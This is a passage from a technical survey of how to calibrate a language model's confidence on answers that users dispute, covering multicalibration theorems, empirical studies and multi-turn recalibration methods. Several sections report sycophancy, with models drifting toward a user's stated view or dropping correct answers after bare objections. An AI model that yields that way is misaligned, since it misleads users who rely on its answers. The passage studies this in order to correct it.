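A single calibration is sometimes enough. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a system that estimates how much of the content people see online belongs to a given category. It uses one calibration to convert model scores into rates, which worked well for comparisons between countries. The paper warns that this can fail between subject areas. Art and home decor, for example, may contain different proportions of AI-generated material at the same score. It suggests a statistical test for such differences at each score level. A designer could run the same test on answers flagged as likely to be disputed, comparing their accuracy with that of unflagged answers at the same confidence. If the accuracy doesn't differ, the flagged answers don't need a separate calibration.

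### Users who follow simple rules

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, study a setting closer to disputes, because people choose which advice to reject. In their example, hospitals give physicians a risk score. One physician believes the score underestimates the danger of high blood pressure and ignores the score for patients with that condition. Another ignores it for patients aged 65 and over. The best score for the patients the first physician uses it for may not be the best for the patients the second uses it for, and the hospital can't build a separate score for each physician.

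Their solution is to sort cases into pools within which no rule in a chosen class is more than weakly related to the outcome. More exactly, the covariance between the rule's output and the outcome within each pool is at most α. The system reports the pool's average outcome for every case in it. Let π be a user's rule, with π(X) = 1 for the cases it selects, and let P(π = 1) be the share of the pool it selects. Theorem 6.1 compares the system with any predictor in a chosen set. On the selected cases,

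squared error of the pool average ≤ squared error of the other predictor + 6α / P(π = 1).

The pools must be multicalibrated over the users' rules and over the products of those rules with the predictors. The same pools then work for every user whose rule is in the class.

In the theorem, π marks the cases where the user accepts the advice. The mathematics doesn't depend on that interpretation, so π can also mark the answers a user disputes. The theorem then implies that, if users choose which answers to dispute using simple rules based on the input, no predictor in the comparison set can do much better on the disputed answers.

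The same condition also bounds the calibration gap. The covariance between π and Y in a pool equals P(π = 1) times the difference between the accuracy of the selected answers and that of the whole pool. The covariance is at most α, so this difference is at most α / P(π = 1). The table gives both bounds for α = 0.001.

| Share of the pool that users dispute | Largest calibration gap, α / P | Largest excess squared error, 6α / P |
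|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 points | 0.03 |
| 5% | 2 points | 0.12 |
| 1% | 10 points | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 100 points | 6 |

A system that reported 50% for every answer would have a squared error of 0.25. The last column exceeds 0.25 when users dispute less than 2.4% of a pool, so the theorem then no longer guarantees that the system does better than reporting 50% every time. At 0.1%, neither bound is informative, since no gap can exceed 100 points and no squared error can exceed 1.

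Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the bound gives no useful guarantee for rare selections, but argue that this hardly matters in their setting, where a rare selection means a physician who ignores almost all the advice, so its quality makes little difference. With disputes, the rare cases do matter, because they are the ones in which a user has objected and the system has to decide whether to keep its answer. A designer can restore the guarantee by making α smaller, but that takes more labelled data.

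The restriction to simple rules is essential. Alur and colleagues prove that if users may follow any rule, then for any predictor that does not report the true probability for every input, some rule selects cases on which a constant prediction would have been more accurate. The proof lets the user select the cases where the predictor does badly. Nobody can learn the true probability for every input from a limited sample, so no method can protect against every possible pattern of disputes. Alur and colleagues suggest shallow decision trees as a reasonable class of rules for physicians. It is less clear that such rules describe chatbot users, because their expertise varies widely and many dispute answers when they are in a bad mood.

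### When the user knows more than the input contains

All these results assume that, apart from chance, disputes depend only on the input. In the earlier example, users disputed 58 of 1,000 answers given at 90% confidence. If no rule the system can compute distinguishes among those 1,000 answers, each has the same dispute propensity, 5.8%. The weighted condition then reduces to ordinary calibration, which the system already satisfies, so the correction leaves the disputed answers at 90% confidence even though only 31% of them are right. The second line of the algebra fails because users in this example are twenty times more likely to dispute a wrong answer than a right one that the system can't distinguish from it. The remaining error depends on the covariance between disputes and correctness.

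Ignorability holds trivially if the full question and answer determine whether the answer is right, because a dispute then adds no information. But the true propensity would then depend on whatever makes the answer wrong, so a rule would have to detect the error to compute it. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a dispute adds information beyond what the system's own rules can extract from the text. It may, either because the user is better at reading the text or because the user knows something that isn't in it.

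Alur and colleagues compared eight leading image classifiers with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, looking for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. On average, the radiologists did no better than the classifiers. But on the 148 X-rays where all eight classifiers reported atelectasis, one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients who didn't have it, while missing 16% of those who did. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so this one was reading information in the image that none of the classifiers had used, and better prediction rules could close this gap. Similarly, a user who notices a slip in a proof is using information that was already in the input.

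Better rules don't help when the information lies outside the text. A user may have the medicine's packaging on the table, or may know that a meeting has moved to Thursday. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends multicalibration to groups that depend jointly on the input and the outcome, to handle changes that ignorability rules out. A designer could compute weights for these groups during training, when the right answers are known. But at answering time the system can't identify which of the 1,000 answers users will dispute, and lowering them all to 31% would make its confidence 63 points too low on the 942 that users don't dispute.

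Alur and colleagues provide a test that can reveal the problem. Suppose that, within each pool, some yes-or-no rule in the class accounts for all the information about the outcome in a person's judgement. They prove that the covariance between the judgement and the outcome is then at most √(α/2) in absolute value. A dispute is one such judgement. In the example, the covariance between dispute and correctness is 0.018 − 0.9 × 0.058, or about −0.034. If the 1,000 answers form a pool with α = 0.001, the limit is 0.022, so the disputes contain information that no rule in the class explains.

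The test requires the designer to check whether disputed answers are right, which the weighting method did not. It also has little power when disputes are rare. In a pool that is 90% right, the covariance can't exceed 0.9 times the share of answers that users dispute. If users dispute fewer than about 2.5% of answers, the covariance stays below the limit even when every disputed answer is wrong.

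## The case that ordinary calibration is enough

Correcting a model's confidence in answers that users are likely to dispute takes labelled answers, rules for forming groups and an algorithm that can overfit. A sceptic would call most of this work unnecessary, because a large network trained on enough data has already learned most of the patterns that a simple rule could find. If the network's confidence is calibrated overall, the sceptic would expect it to be nearly calibrated within groups too. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, raise the objection that the examples a designer holds back for multicalibration could have been used to train the original model. The correction is worth making only if it helps the groups more than the extra training would have.

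### Multicalibration from minimising a loss

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) provides the theoretical support. Training usually minimises a loss, such as the mean squared error between predictions and outcomes. The paper proves that, for most network sizes, a network whose squared error is close to the lowest possible for its size is already multicalibrated over the groups that a smaller network can identify.

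They represent groups by auditors, functions c(X, f(X)) with values between −1 and 1 that can use both the input and the confidence. An auditor might equal 1 for geometry questions answered at 90% confidence and 0 for everything else. Confidence is multicalibrated to within γ if

| E[c(X, f(X)) × (Y − f(X))] | ≤ γ for every auditor c in the class.

Let the auditors be all networks with k nodes, and let f be a network with n nodes whose squared error is within ε of the lowest that any n-node network can reach. Then f is multicalibrated to within γ = √(α + ε) for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n. The theorem holds for any positive α, and a smaller α gives a tighter guarantee but allows more exceptions.

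The proof builds on the patching argument. Suppose an auditor c finds a bias β = E[c × (Y − f)]. Adding β × c to the confidence lowers the squared error by at least β². The corrected predictor is also a network, with n nodes for f, k for the auditor and two more to keep the result between 0 and 1. So if the bias is large, k + 2 extra nodes would cut the loss substantially. But the lowest achievable loss starts at no more than 1, never rises as networks grow and can't go below 0, so there are at most (k + 2)/α network sizes at which k + 2 extra nodes would lower it by more than α. At every other size, β² is at most α + ε.

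For example, with k = 1,000, α = 0.0001 and a perfectly minimised loss, γ is 0.01 and there are at most about 10 million unlucky sizes, or 1% of the sizes up to a billion nodes. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a size chosen for unrelated reasons is unlikely to be one of them. They also show that adding a suitable size penalty to the loss avoids the problem.

Like the earlier bounds, this guarantee is weaker for small groups. At γ = 0.01, a group with 5.8% of the answers could be off by 17 points. Reducing that to 1.7 points requires α = 0.000001, which allows a billion unlucky sizes.

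The theorem also assumes unlimited data and computing power, and it doesn't establish that standard training methods get close to the lowest loss. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that training automatically produces multicalibration. They suggest that large language models may be nearer the ideal than most networks, because they typically make only one pass through their training data, which resembles minimising the loss on fresh examples. However, the loss in the theorem measures errors in predicting Y, which is whether the answer is right. Language models mostly learn to predict the next word, so the theorem applies more directly to a separate network trained to predict correctness.

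### Tests on more than a thousand models

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested how far this holds in practice. They used five tabular datasets, two text datasets and two image datasets, and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. They trained over 1,000 models on the tabular data alone and ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times in total.

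The study compared ordinary training alone, training followed by ordinary recalibration, and training followed by multicalibration. The ordinary recalibration methods included Platt scaling, which passes the model's scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. The multicalibration methods were the patching algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and a newer family of algorithms based on two-player games. The table gives the worst group's calibration error in four of the tests, measured with a smoothed version of ECE.

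| Model and data | Training only | Isotonic regression | Patching | Game-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.081 |

Their first finding, which favours the sceptic, is that models calibrated after ordinary training tended to be multicalibrated as well. For simple neural networks on tabular data, multicalibration brought little or no improvement, except on a dataset of mortgage applications. The second is that multicalibration helped initially badly calibrated models, such as naive Bayes, and also large image and language models. Patching reduced the worst group's error in five of the six tests on images and text. The third is that ordinary recalibration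 sometimes did almost as well. For DistilBERT, the language model in the table, isotonic regression did better than either multicalibration method.

Multicalibration also lowered the neural network's accuracy on the medical survey from 86.4% to 83.5%. Results depended heavily on the algorithm's settings, and trying them all took one to two hours for a single model on a typical tabular dataset. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend running an ordinary method first and checking whether the worst group's error is already acceptable.

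Some of these problems may come from the older algorithms rather than from multicalibration itself. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon explain that those algorithms sort predictions into bins in every round, so a bad choice of bin width can do more damage each time. *MCGrad*, which doesn't bin predictions between rounds, has performed better. In live tests at Meta, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models.

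### Evidence from language models

The sceptic's argument starts from a model that is already well calibrated, but many language models aren't. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study of commercial models, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that the models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Ordinary recalibration can remove the average error, but if easy and hard questions receive the same confidence, their opposite errors will remain.

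The useful comparison is therefore between ordinary recalibration and methods that also use groups. Three studies report mean squared error for both.

| Study and test | Raw confidence | Ordinary recalibration | With groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detommaso and colleagues, MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.225 |
| Detommaso and colleagues, TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.197 |
| Liu and Wu, biographies | 0.475 | 0.152 | 0.143 |
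| Fedorova and colleagues, MMLU | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.112 |
| Fedorova and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.139 |
| Fedorova and colleagues, TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.163 |
| Fedorova and colleagues, PopQA | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.109 |

The sceptic is right that most of the improvement in these tests comes from ordinary recalibration, which accounts for between 65% and 97% of the total.

The earliest results show the smallest gains from using groups. Detommaso and colleagues tested four models from 2022 and 2023, none with more than 13 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style multiple-choice questions, using groups reduced the error by only 0.003 more than ordinary recalibration did. On a set of mathematics problems, it made no difference. The original patching algorithm did worse than ordinary recalibration on all six sets, which fits the overfitting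 that Hansen and colleagues found.

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, show that a small overall calibration error can hide a large error in one group. They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write biographies of 8,541 people, split the text into separate claims and checked each one. They formed 77 groups from attributes of the people described, such as sex, and from pairs of attributes. One of their confidence scores was the share of repeated biographies that contained the same claim. After Platt scaling of this score for Llama's claims, the root-mean-square calibration error was about 1.5 points overall but 24 points in the worst group. A regression with a term for each group, which aims only at multiaccuracy, cut the worst group's error to 8 points. The overall squared error barely changed, because a small group contributes little to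 it, and disputed answers may also be a small group.

Gains are larger for computer code, which researchers can check automatically. In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) tested 171,420 programs that three open-weight reasoning models wrote for three benchmarks, and grouped them by complexity, length and programming language. Their skill score is the proportion by which a method reduces squared error compared with always reporting the average accuracy, so 0 means no improvement and 1 is perfect.

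They report gains of 1.03 over raw likelihoods and 0.37 over ordinary calibration. The 0.37 gain seems closer to a good case than a typical one. It matches the result for DeepSeek's model on one benchmark, where the score rose from 0.11 to 0.48. Across all eight combinations of model and benchmark in their results, the improved patching method of Detommaso and colleagues gains an average of about 0.19 over ordinary binning, with a range from 0.03 to 0.53. The original patching algorithm scored below both ordinary methods in seven of the eight combinations.

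Multicalibration could still bring large gains for particular groups. For Rust programs written by Qwen3-Coder, the typical calibration error was 75 points for the raw likelihoods, 50 after Platt scaling and 19 after multicalibration. A designer who looked only at overall calibration would have missed most of this improvement.

The most recent study is the least favourable to the view that ordinary calibration is enough. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on four sets of questions. They used groups based on topic and groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it considers several plausible answers or revises an earlier claim. Using both kinds of group reduced squared error by 18% to 26% compared with ordinary recalibration. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups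 accounted for a reduction of 4.5% to 15%.

One of their examples closely resembles the problem with disputes. After calibration by topic, answers about computer security with confidence between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups. Each group contains only a few dozen answers, but a gap of 40 points is too large to attribute to chance.

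Fedorova and colleagues also prove that extra groups can lower the squared error only if they carry information about the predictor's mistakes that the existing groups miss. Even then an improvement isn't certain, because the algorithm always makes the largest available correction first and may end up with a worse predictor. A group of answers that users are likely to dispute would have to meet the same condition.

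All four studies used open-weight models with at most about 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how much calibrating by group would help the strongest current models.

### Why the argument does not extend to disputes

None of these experiments measured how users reacted to an answer. They grouped data by personal attributes, topics, words in a comment, or features of code or written reasoning, all of which a program can compute before a user replies. The results, whichever side they favour, are therefore evidence about groups where disputes are likely, but not about actual disputes.

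The loss-minimisation theorem has the same limit. Its proof shows that when the confidence is biased on a group, adding β × c to it gives a better predictor. This works because a network can compute c from the input. A network that runs before the user replies can't compute C, the dispute, so its confidence can be badly wrong on disputed answers even when its loss is as low as possible. Błasiok and colleagues caution that multicalibration cannot protect groups that the input doesn't identify.

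Weighting answers by their dispute propensity controls the error on disputed answers only under ignorability. Without that assumption, a covariance term is left over:

E[C × (Y − f(X))] = E[e(X) × (Y − f(X))] + E[Cov(C, Y | X)].

Here X is whatever the system can extract from the input. The first term may already be small for a well-trained model, as the sceptic expects, and if it isn't, multicalibration can reduce it. But the second term doesn't contain the confidence f, so adjusting f before the reply can't change that term.

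In the earlier example of 1,000 answers that the system can't tell apart, the second term accounts for the whole 59-point error. Before the user replies, the lowest possible squared error is 0.090, which comes from reporting 90% for every answer. A predictor that also used the disputes as input would report 31% for the disputed answers and 94% for the others, which would lower the squared error by about 24%, to 0.069. More training on questions and answers can't produce that improvement, because only the user's reply shows whether an answer is disputed.

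## Recalibrating after the dispute has arrived

A model receives the user's dispute before it responds again. A designer can therefore calibrate the model's confidence a second time, with the user's reply as part of the input, instead of trying to predict disputes.

In the example of 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, a system with records of similar cases could lower its confidence to 31% for the 58 disputed answers and raise it to 94% for the rest once the disputes arrive. The calculation requires past disputes in which somebody checked whether the answer was right, but it doesn't require knowing the dispute propensity or assuming ignorability.

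A reply usually contains more information than that the user disputes the answer. Suppose 28 of the 58 users only ask whether the model is sure, and the model is right in 14 of those cases. The other 30 state a different answer, and the model is right in only 4. Calibrating the two kinds of dispute separately gives 50% and 13%, instead of 31% for both. Users may also say how certain they are, which can define further groups.

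After a dispute, a confidence estimate can refer to the first answer or to a revised one. The theoretical results concern an outcome that stays fixed throughout the conversation, such as whether the first answer is right, but the most successful method for language models scores the model's last answer.

### Groups set by the user's own confidence

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) studies people who combine a classifier's confidence with their own. For instance, a doctor may receive a classifier's estimate of how likely a treatment is to help, and also have their own opinion, based partly on things the classifier can't observe. The paper assumes that a rational person never becomes less willing to act when either confidence rises and everything else stays the same.

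Their Theorem 3 shows that this sensible habit can lead to worse decisions than necessary even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated. The table below illustrates this with invented probabilities that a model's answer is right. The four combinations are equally common.

| | User doubts the answer | User trusts the answer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reports 40% | 10% right | 70% right | 40% right |
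| System reports 60% | 80% right | 40% right | 60% right |

The system is perfectly calibrated, and the user's judgement is also informative, since the answers the user trusts are right 55% of the time and the others 45%. The best policy is to rely on an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Here that means rejecting answers that the system rates at 60% and the user trusts, while accepting answers that have either the 60% rating or the user's trust, but not both. A user who trusts answers more as confidence rises can't follow this policy. The best such a user can do is accept all answers except those in the top left cell, which leads to the right decision 70% of the time instead of 75%.

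A better classifier doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The problem can arise even if the classifier outputs the exact probability given all its inputs, because the person has other information.

The remedy is to align the two confidences. Roughly, a system is α-aligned if moving to a combination where one or both confidences are higher never lowers accuracy by more than α. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that some policy of the sensible kind is then close to the best possible. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, that policy falls short of the best by at most 2.5α, which is 5 percentage points when α is 0.02.

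Theorem 8 links this to multicalibration. The groups are the levels of the user's own confidence, and it is enough to calibrate the system to within α/2 in each. To see why, take two combinations in which the system reports b₁ and b₂, with b₁ ≤ b₂, and let r₁ and r₂ be the shares of answers that are right. Each share is within α/2 of the reported confidence, so

r₁ ≤ b₁ + α/2 ≤ b₂ + α/2 ≤ r₂ + α,

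which is the alignment condition. (The full proof also allows for a small fraction of exceptions in each group.) These groups don't overlap, because a user has only one level of confidence at a time. A designer can therefore run an ordinary recalibration method within each group and skip the repeated patching.

The 2023 paper tested the idea on existing data, using 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone on only one task, identifying cities from photographs. That task also had the best alignment, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

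*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment that controlled the alignment directly. In it, 703 people each played 24 rounds of a card game. In each round, the player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile and stated their confidence in the guess. The player then saw the AI's confidence and could revise the guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by construction. The experimenters varied the alignment by biasing which 21 cards the player saw.

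The largest violation of alignment was 0.20 in the worst-aligned group, and 0.10 and 0.06 in two better-aligned groups. Players who started with a poor guess ended with the best available one at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group. But the groups saw different selections of cards, so the players' own evidence differed as well as the alignment.

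The cleaner test kept the same biased selection of cards and changed only the AI's confidence, which the experimenters multicalibrated on players' stated confidence using data from 302 other participants. The largest violation fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but players made the best final guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong for players who started with the best guess (a Bayes factor above 100) and weak for those who didn't (2.59). Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that more calibration data or finer bins would increase the benefit. The experiment supports the theory but gives little reason to expect large improvements in people's decisions.

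Players in the game also stated their confidence before they saw the AI's, whereas a chatbot user reacts to an answer already on the screen, and many users don't react at all. The argument about rational decisions therefore doesn't apply directly to disputes. The calibration part does, because it requires only that the system can identify the group when it reports its second confidence.

### Calibration at every round

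A dispute can continue for several rounds, with each side revising its view. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) develop a theory of such exchanges in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*. In their main setting, a model and a person have different information about the same case and take turns stating the probability of an outcome. Once their probabilities are close, they stop, learn the outcome and move on to the next case.

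The model satisfies conversation calibration if, in every round k in which it speaks and for all values v and v′,

E[ Y − v | the model reports v in round k, the user reported v′ in round k − 1 ] = 0,

averaging over the conversations that reach round k. For example, among conversations in which the user has just put the chance at 10% and the model now puts it at 40%, the outcome should occur 40% of the time. The user's last message therefore plays the part of the group.

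The condition is practical because it ignores everything said before the last message. If each side uses ten levels of probability, every round has 10 × 10 = 100 combinations to keep calibrated. Conditioning on the whole conversation would give 100,000 combinations by the fifth round, and most would occur too rarely to check. A perfect Bayesian reasoner with correct prior beliefs would be calibrated on all of them, but the theorems don't require that.

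Collina and colleagues prove that an efficient procedure can turn any predictive model into one that is approximately conversation-calibrated against any user, even if the user is dishonest, inconsistent or poorly informed. The procedure keeps the model's first prediction and adjusts only the later ones. After each conversation, it receives the outcome and uses it to correct predictions in later conversations, with methods whose accumulated error stays small for any sequence of outcomes.

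This reliance on outcomes is a serious obstacle for chatbots. A hospital usually finds out whether a patient had the disease, but a chatbot's operator rarely finds out whether a disputed answer was right. The guarantee also covers only averages over many conversations, so the confidence may be unreasonable in any particular one.

Conversation calibration alone does not keep a model accurate. Suppose a model initially gave half the disputed answers 90% confidence and was right on 60% of them, and gave the other half 50% confidence and was right on 20%. If it reported 40% after every dispute, it would satisfy the condition but no longer distinguish the two kinds of answer. A designer can avoid this by also grouping answers by their initial confidence.

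### How quickly two calibrated parties agree

The main theorem concerns conversations in which the user is conversation-calibrated too. For any ε and δ, and over enough cases, the two sides come within ε of each other after at most

1 / (ε²δ)

rounds, in all but a fraction δ of the cases. They also end with more accurate predictions than either side had at the start.

The proof resembles the one for the patching algorithm. Suppose one party has just reported v′ and the other replies with v. If the second party is calibrated given v′, the average outcome in such cases is v, so replacing v′ with v lowers the average squared error in those cases by (v − v′)². While the two disagree, this reduction is at least ε². If more than a fraction δ of conversations continue, each round lowers the average squared error over all conversations by more than δε². That error lies between 0 and 1, so the number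 of such rounds is limited.

With ε and δ both at 0.1, the bound is 1,000 rounds, far more than any user would tolerate. This is a worst case, and real exchanges may end much sooner. A variant in which each side shares only its preferred action needs at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 here, before each side estimates that the other's choice is nearly as good as its own.

The variant with actions suits disputes better because few users state probabilities. The actions might be to rely on an answer, check it or reject it. The model's forecast then has to be unbiased for each of the nine combinations of the model's recommended action and the action the user last named.

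A designer can make the model conversation-calibrated but can't do the same for the user. Someone who objects out of habit, or who repeats the same objection whatever the model replies, may not be conversation-calibrated. The guarantee of quick agreement then no longer holds, although the model remains calibrated.

Agreement also doesn't show that the parties have pooled their information. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Collaborative Prediction*. Alice and Bob each see the result of a separate fair coin toss and predict whether the two results differ. Each puts the chance at 50%, so they agree at once, even though they would know the answer for certain if they shared their results.

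Collina and colleagues prove that the parties can do much better under a "weak learning" condition, which requires that whenever a predictor using both sides' information beats a constant guess, some predictor using only one side's information also beats it, even if only slightly. The coin example violates this condition. Bounded linear predictors satisfy it, and for them they give a protocol whose final predictions are, on average over a long run, about as accurate as those of the best linear predictor that uses all the information. Each party must meet a stronger requirement than conversation calibration, which is that for each pair of successive predictions, its own predictions are at least as accurate as those of any alternative in its class.

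The same paper shows that several rounds can be necessary. In one constructed case, no combination of the two parties' initial predictions performs as well as a prediction based on all the information. A user's objection may likewise convey too little of what the user knows, and asking for the reason could then help more than adjusting the confidence.

### A test with cooperating models

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tested conversation calibration on language models in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. They model a common fault, in which a speaker drifts towards whatever the other party has just said:

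reported = ½ + c × (p − ½) + λ × (previous − ½).

Here p is the probability the speaker should report, c measures over- or underconfidence, and a positive λ measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree regardless of the evidence. Suppose a user puts the chance that an answer is right at 10%, and the model should report 70% after taking the user's estimate into account. With c = 1 and λ = 0.5, it reports 50%. A calibrator can learn to undo this shift and recover 70% if it receives the user's 10% along with the model's 50%. It needs both because the model could also report 50% after a different user message and different evidence.

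In the main test, two copies of a model each saw half of a small maze and exchanged probabilities for the next move. Shi and colleagues trained a calibrator for each round on labelled conversations from 100 mazes, then tested the calibrators on 30 other mazes. After four rounds, calibration at least doubled the average success rate for all four models, which included GPT-5. Without calibration, exchanging stated probabilities was often no better than exchanging proposed moves.

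Part of this gain comes from an imbalance in the correct moves, which were down or right 97% of the time. Simply replacing predictions of up or left worked about as well as the calibrator for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5. The partners were models that always replied and worked toward the same result, unlike many users who dispute an answer.

### Adding the user's behaviour to the confidence score

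Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) propose a simpler correction in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*. Their method, SyRoUP, extends Platt scaling. To the fitted curve from a raw score Z to a probability P, it adds a list of indicators, u, for the user's behaviour:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = αZ + β + γ₁·u + Z × (γ₂·u).

Exactly one indicator equals 1, depending on whether the user made no suggestion, made one without stating a confidence, claimed to be about 20% sure, or claimed to be about 80% sure. Each behaviour gets its own curve, which the vector γ₁ shifts and γ₂ changes in slope. When both are zero, the formula reduces to ordinary Platt scaling.

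The table shows results for a score based on the probability of the words in the answer. The results are measured by the Brier skill score, the share of the variation in correctness that the confidence explains. Conversation forecasting means predicting how an unfinished conversation will end.

| Task and simulated users | Platt scaling | SyRoUP |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, users with calibrated confidence | −0.6% | 5.0% |
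| Forecasting, users with uninformative confidence | −0.1% | 0.2% |
| Question answering, every suggestion wrong | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Question answering, every suggestion right | 2.0% | 13.1% |

SyRoUP clearly helped when a user's stated confidence matched how often the user was right. When users were right half the time regardless of their stated confidence, SyRoUP made little difference for this score, and ordinary Platt scaling did better for the other two scores in the study. Even the improved scores explain only a small part of the variation.

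The suggestions in this study appeared in the prompt before the model answered, so they weren't disputes. A designer could use the same formula after a dispute, with indicators for the form of the objection. Sicilia and colleagues simulated all their users and call for tests with real ones.

The form of an objection matters a great deal. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, which first answered 119 correctly, and then varied only the next message.

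| User's next message | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 5 | 0 | 57% |
| Objects without giving an alternative | 71 | 12 | 30% |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 | 45% |
| Objects and states the right answer | 15 | 65 | 85% |

Most of the 15 losses in the last row came from the automatic scoring, not from real changes for the worse. A system can easily tell whether an objection includes an alternative answer, so objections with and without one can be separate groups. It is harder to tell whether the alternative is right, and the accuracy in a group that pools the last two rows would depend on how often real users suggest the right answer.

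### Calibrating the revised answer

The largest reported improvement comes from MTCal, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*. They asked a model a question, challenged its answer with a persuasive message drawn at random from a list, and measured calibration error at each turn.

MTCal uses a small neural network, called a probe, that reads the language model's internal state and outputs a confidence. Zhang and colleagues sort the answers from each turn of the conversation separately into bins by raw confidence and compute the share of correct answers in each bin. They then train a single probe for all turns to predict these shares, leaving the language model unchanged.

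The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Method | Error at first turn | Error at second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 6.43% | 26.41% |
| Platt scaling | 12.93% | 26.44% |
| Probe trained with all turns pooled | 6.60% | 21.29% |
| MTCal | 5.04% | 2.31% |

Pooling the turns leaves most of the second-turn error in place, so the improvement depends on treating each turn as its own group. Across three models and three sets of questions, MTCal's second-turn error ranged from 2.3% to 9.2%. It worked nearly as well on question sets it hadn't been trained on. The probe needs the model's internal state, so a company that only rents access to a closed model can't use it.

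These figures concern the answer the model gives after the challenge, not the one the user challenged. On a yes-or-no question the difference doesn't matter, because a reversed answer is right exactly when the first one was wrong. On an open question, a model may abandon a right answer for a wrong one and correctly report 10% confidence in the new answer. A reader can learn almost nothing from that 10% about whether the first answer was right. MTCal therefore helps a reader judge the revised answer, but it doesn't directly show whether the model should have changed its answer.

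Zhang and colleagues address the decision to revise with a separate method that uses the probe's confidence as the model generates text. It kept accuracy more stable under repeated persuasion than two earlier techniques did.

The problem also arises without hostile challenges. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) studied conversations in which a partner supplied a series of hints. Common methods had trouble staying calibrated, and a new method did better but didn't solve the problem.

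### Scripted challenges and disputes that users choose

MTCal's challenges came from a script, but real users don't dispute answers at random. Suppose a designer challenged all 1,000 answers from the earlier example with "I think that's wrong". Calibrating on these challenges would correctly leave the confidence in the first answers at 90%, but that would be far too high for the 58 answers that real users dispute in the same words.

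The revised answer has the same problem, because its accuracy depends on how often the first answer was right. Challenging answers at random doesn't change that rate, but it may be different among the answers users choose to dispute. Probes of the model's internal state could detect some of the difference, but nobody appears to have tested whether MTCal stays calibrated when users choose which answers to dispute.

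Simulated users don't reliably fix this, because whether they dispute an answer can depend more on its correctness than it does for real users. In Huang's study, a GPT-based simulator disputed 21% of the assistant's objections that a judge rated correct and 49% of those rated incorrect, a much larger difference than among real users. If 90% of a pool of answers were right, about 80% of the disputed answers would be right at the simulator's dispute rates, compared with about 88% at real users' rates. A system calibrated on the simulator would therefore be underconfident by about 8 points on answers that real users dispute.

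The result depends on the simulator. Huang found that, on the same conversations, simulators based on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 disputed 43% and 50% of the assistant's objections, while real users disputed about 21%.

Supporters of recalibration can reply that the methods don't require scripted challenges. A designer can fit SyRoUP or MTCal to logged conversations in which users disputed an answer, after checking a sample of the answers. This is a good reply in principle, but it relies on data that the published experiments didn't use. Until someone collects that data, MTCal's 2.31% is best read as evidence that a model's second-turn confidence can be corrected for a known pattern of challenges.

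### Signals that disagree after a dispute

Recalibration starts from a raw confidence signal, and the usual signals diverge once the user objects. Tran compared four signals on the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked how confident it is. Likelihood is calculated from the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. The probe estimates confidence from the model's internal state and was fitted only on first answers. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.

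The table shows what happened when a user objected and suggested a wrong answer. The ranking score is the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

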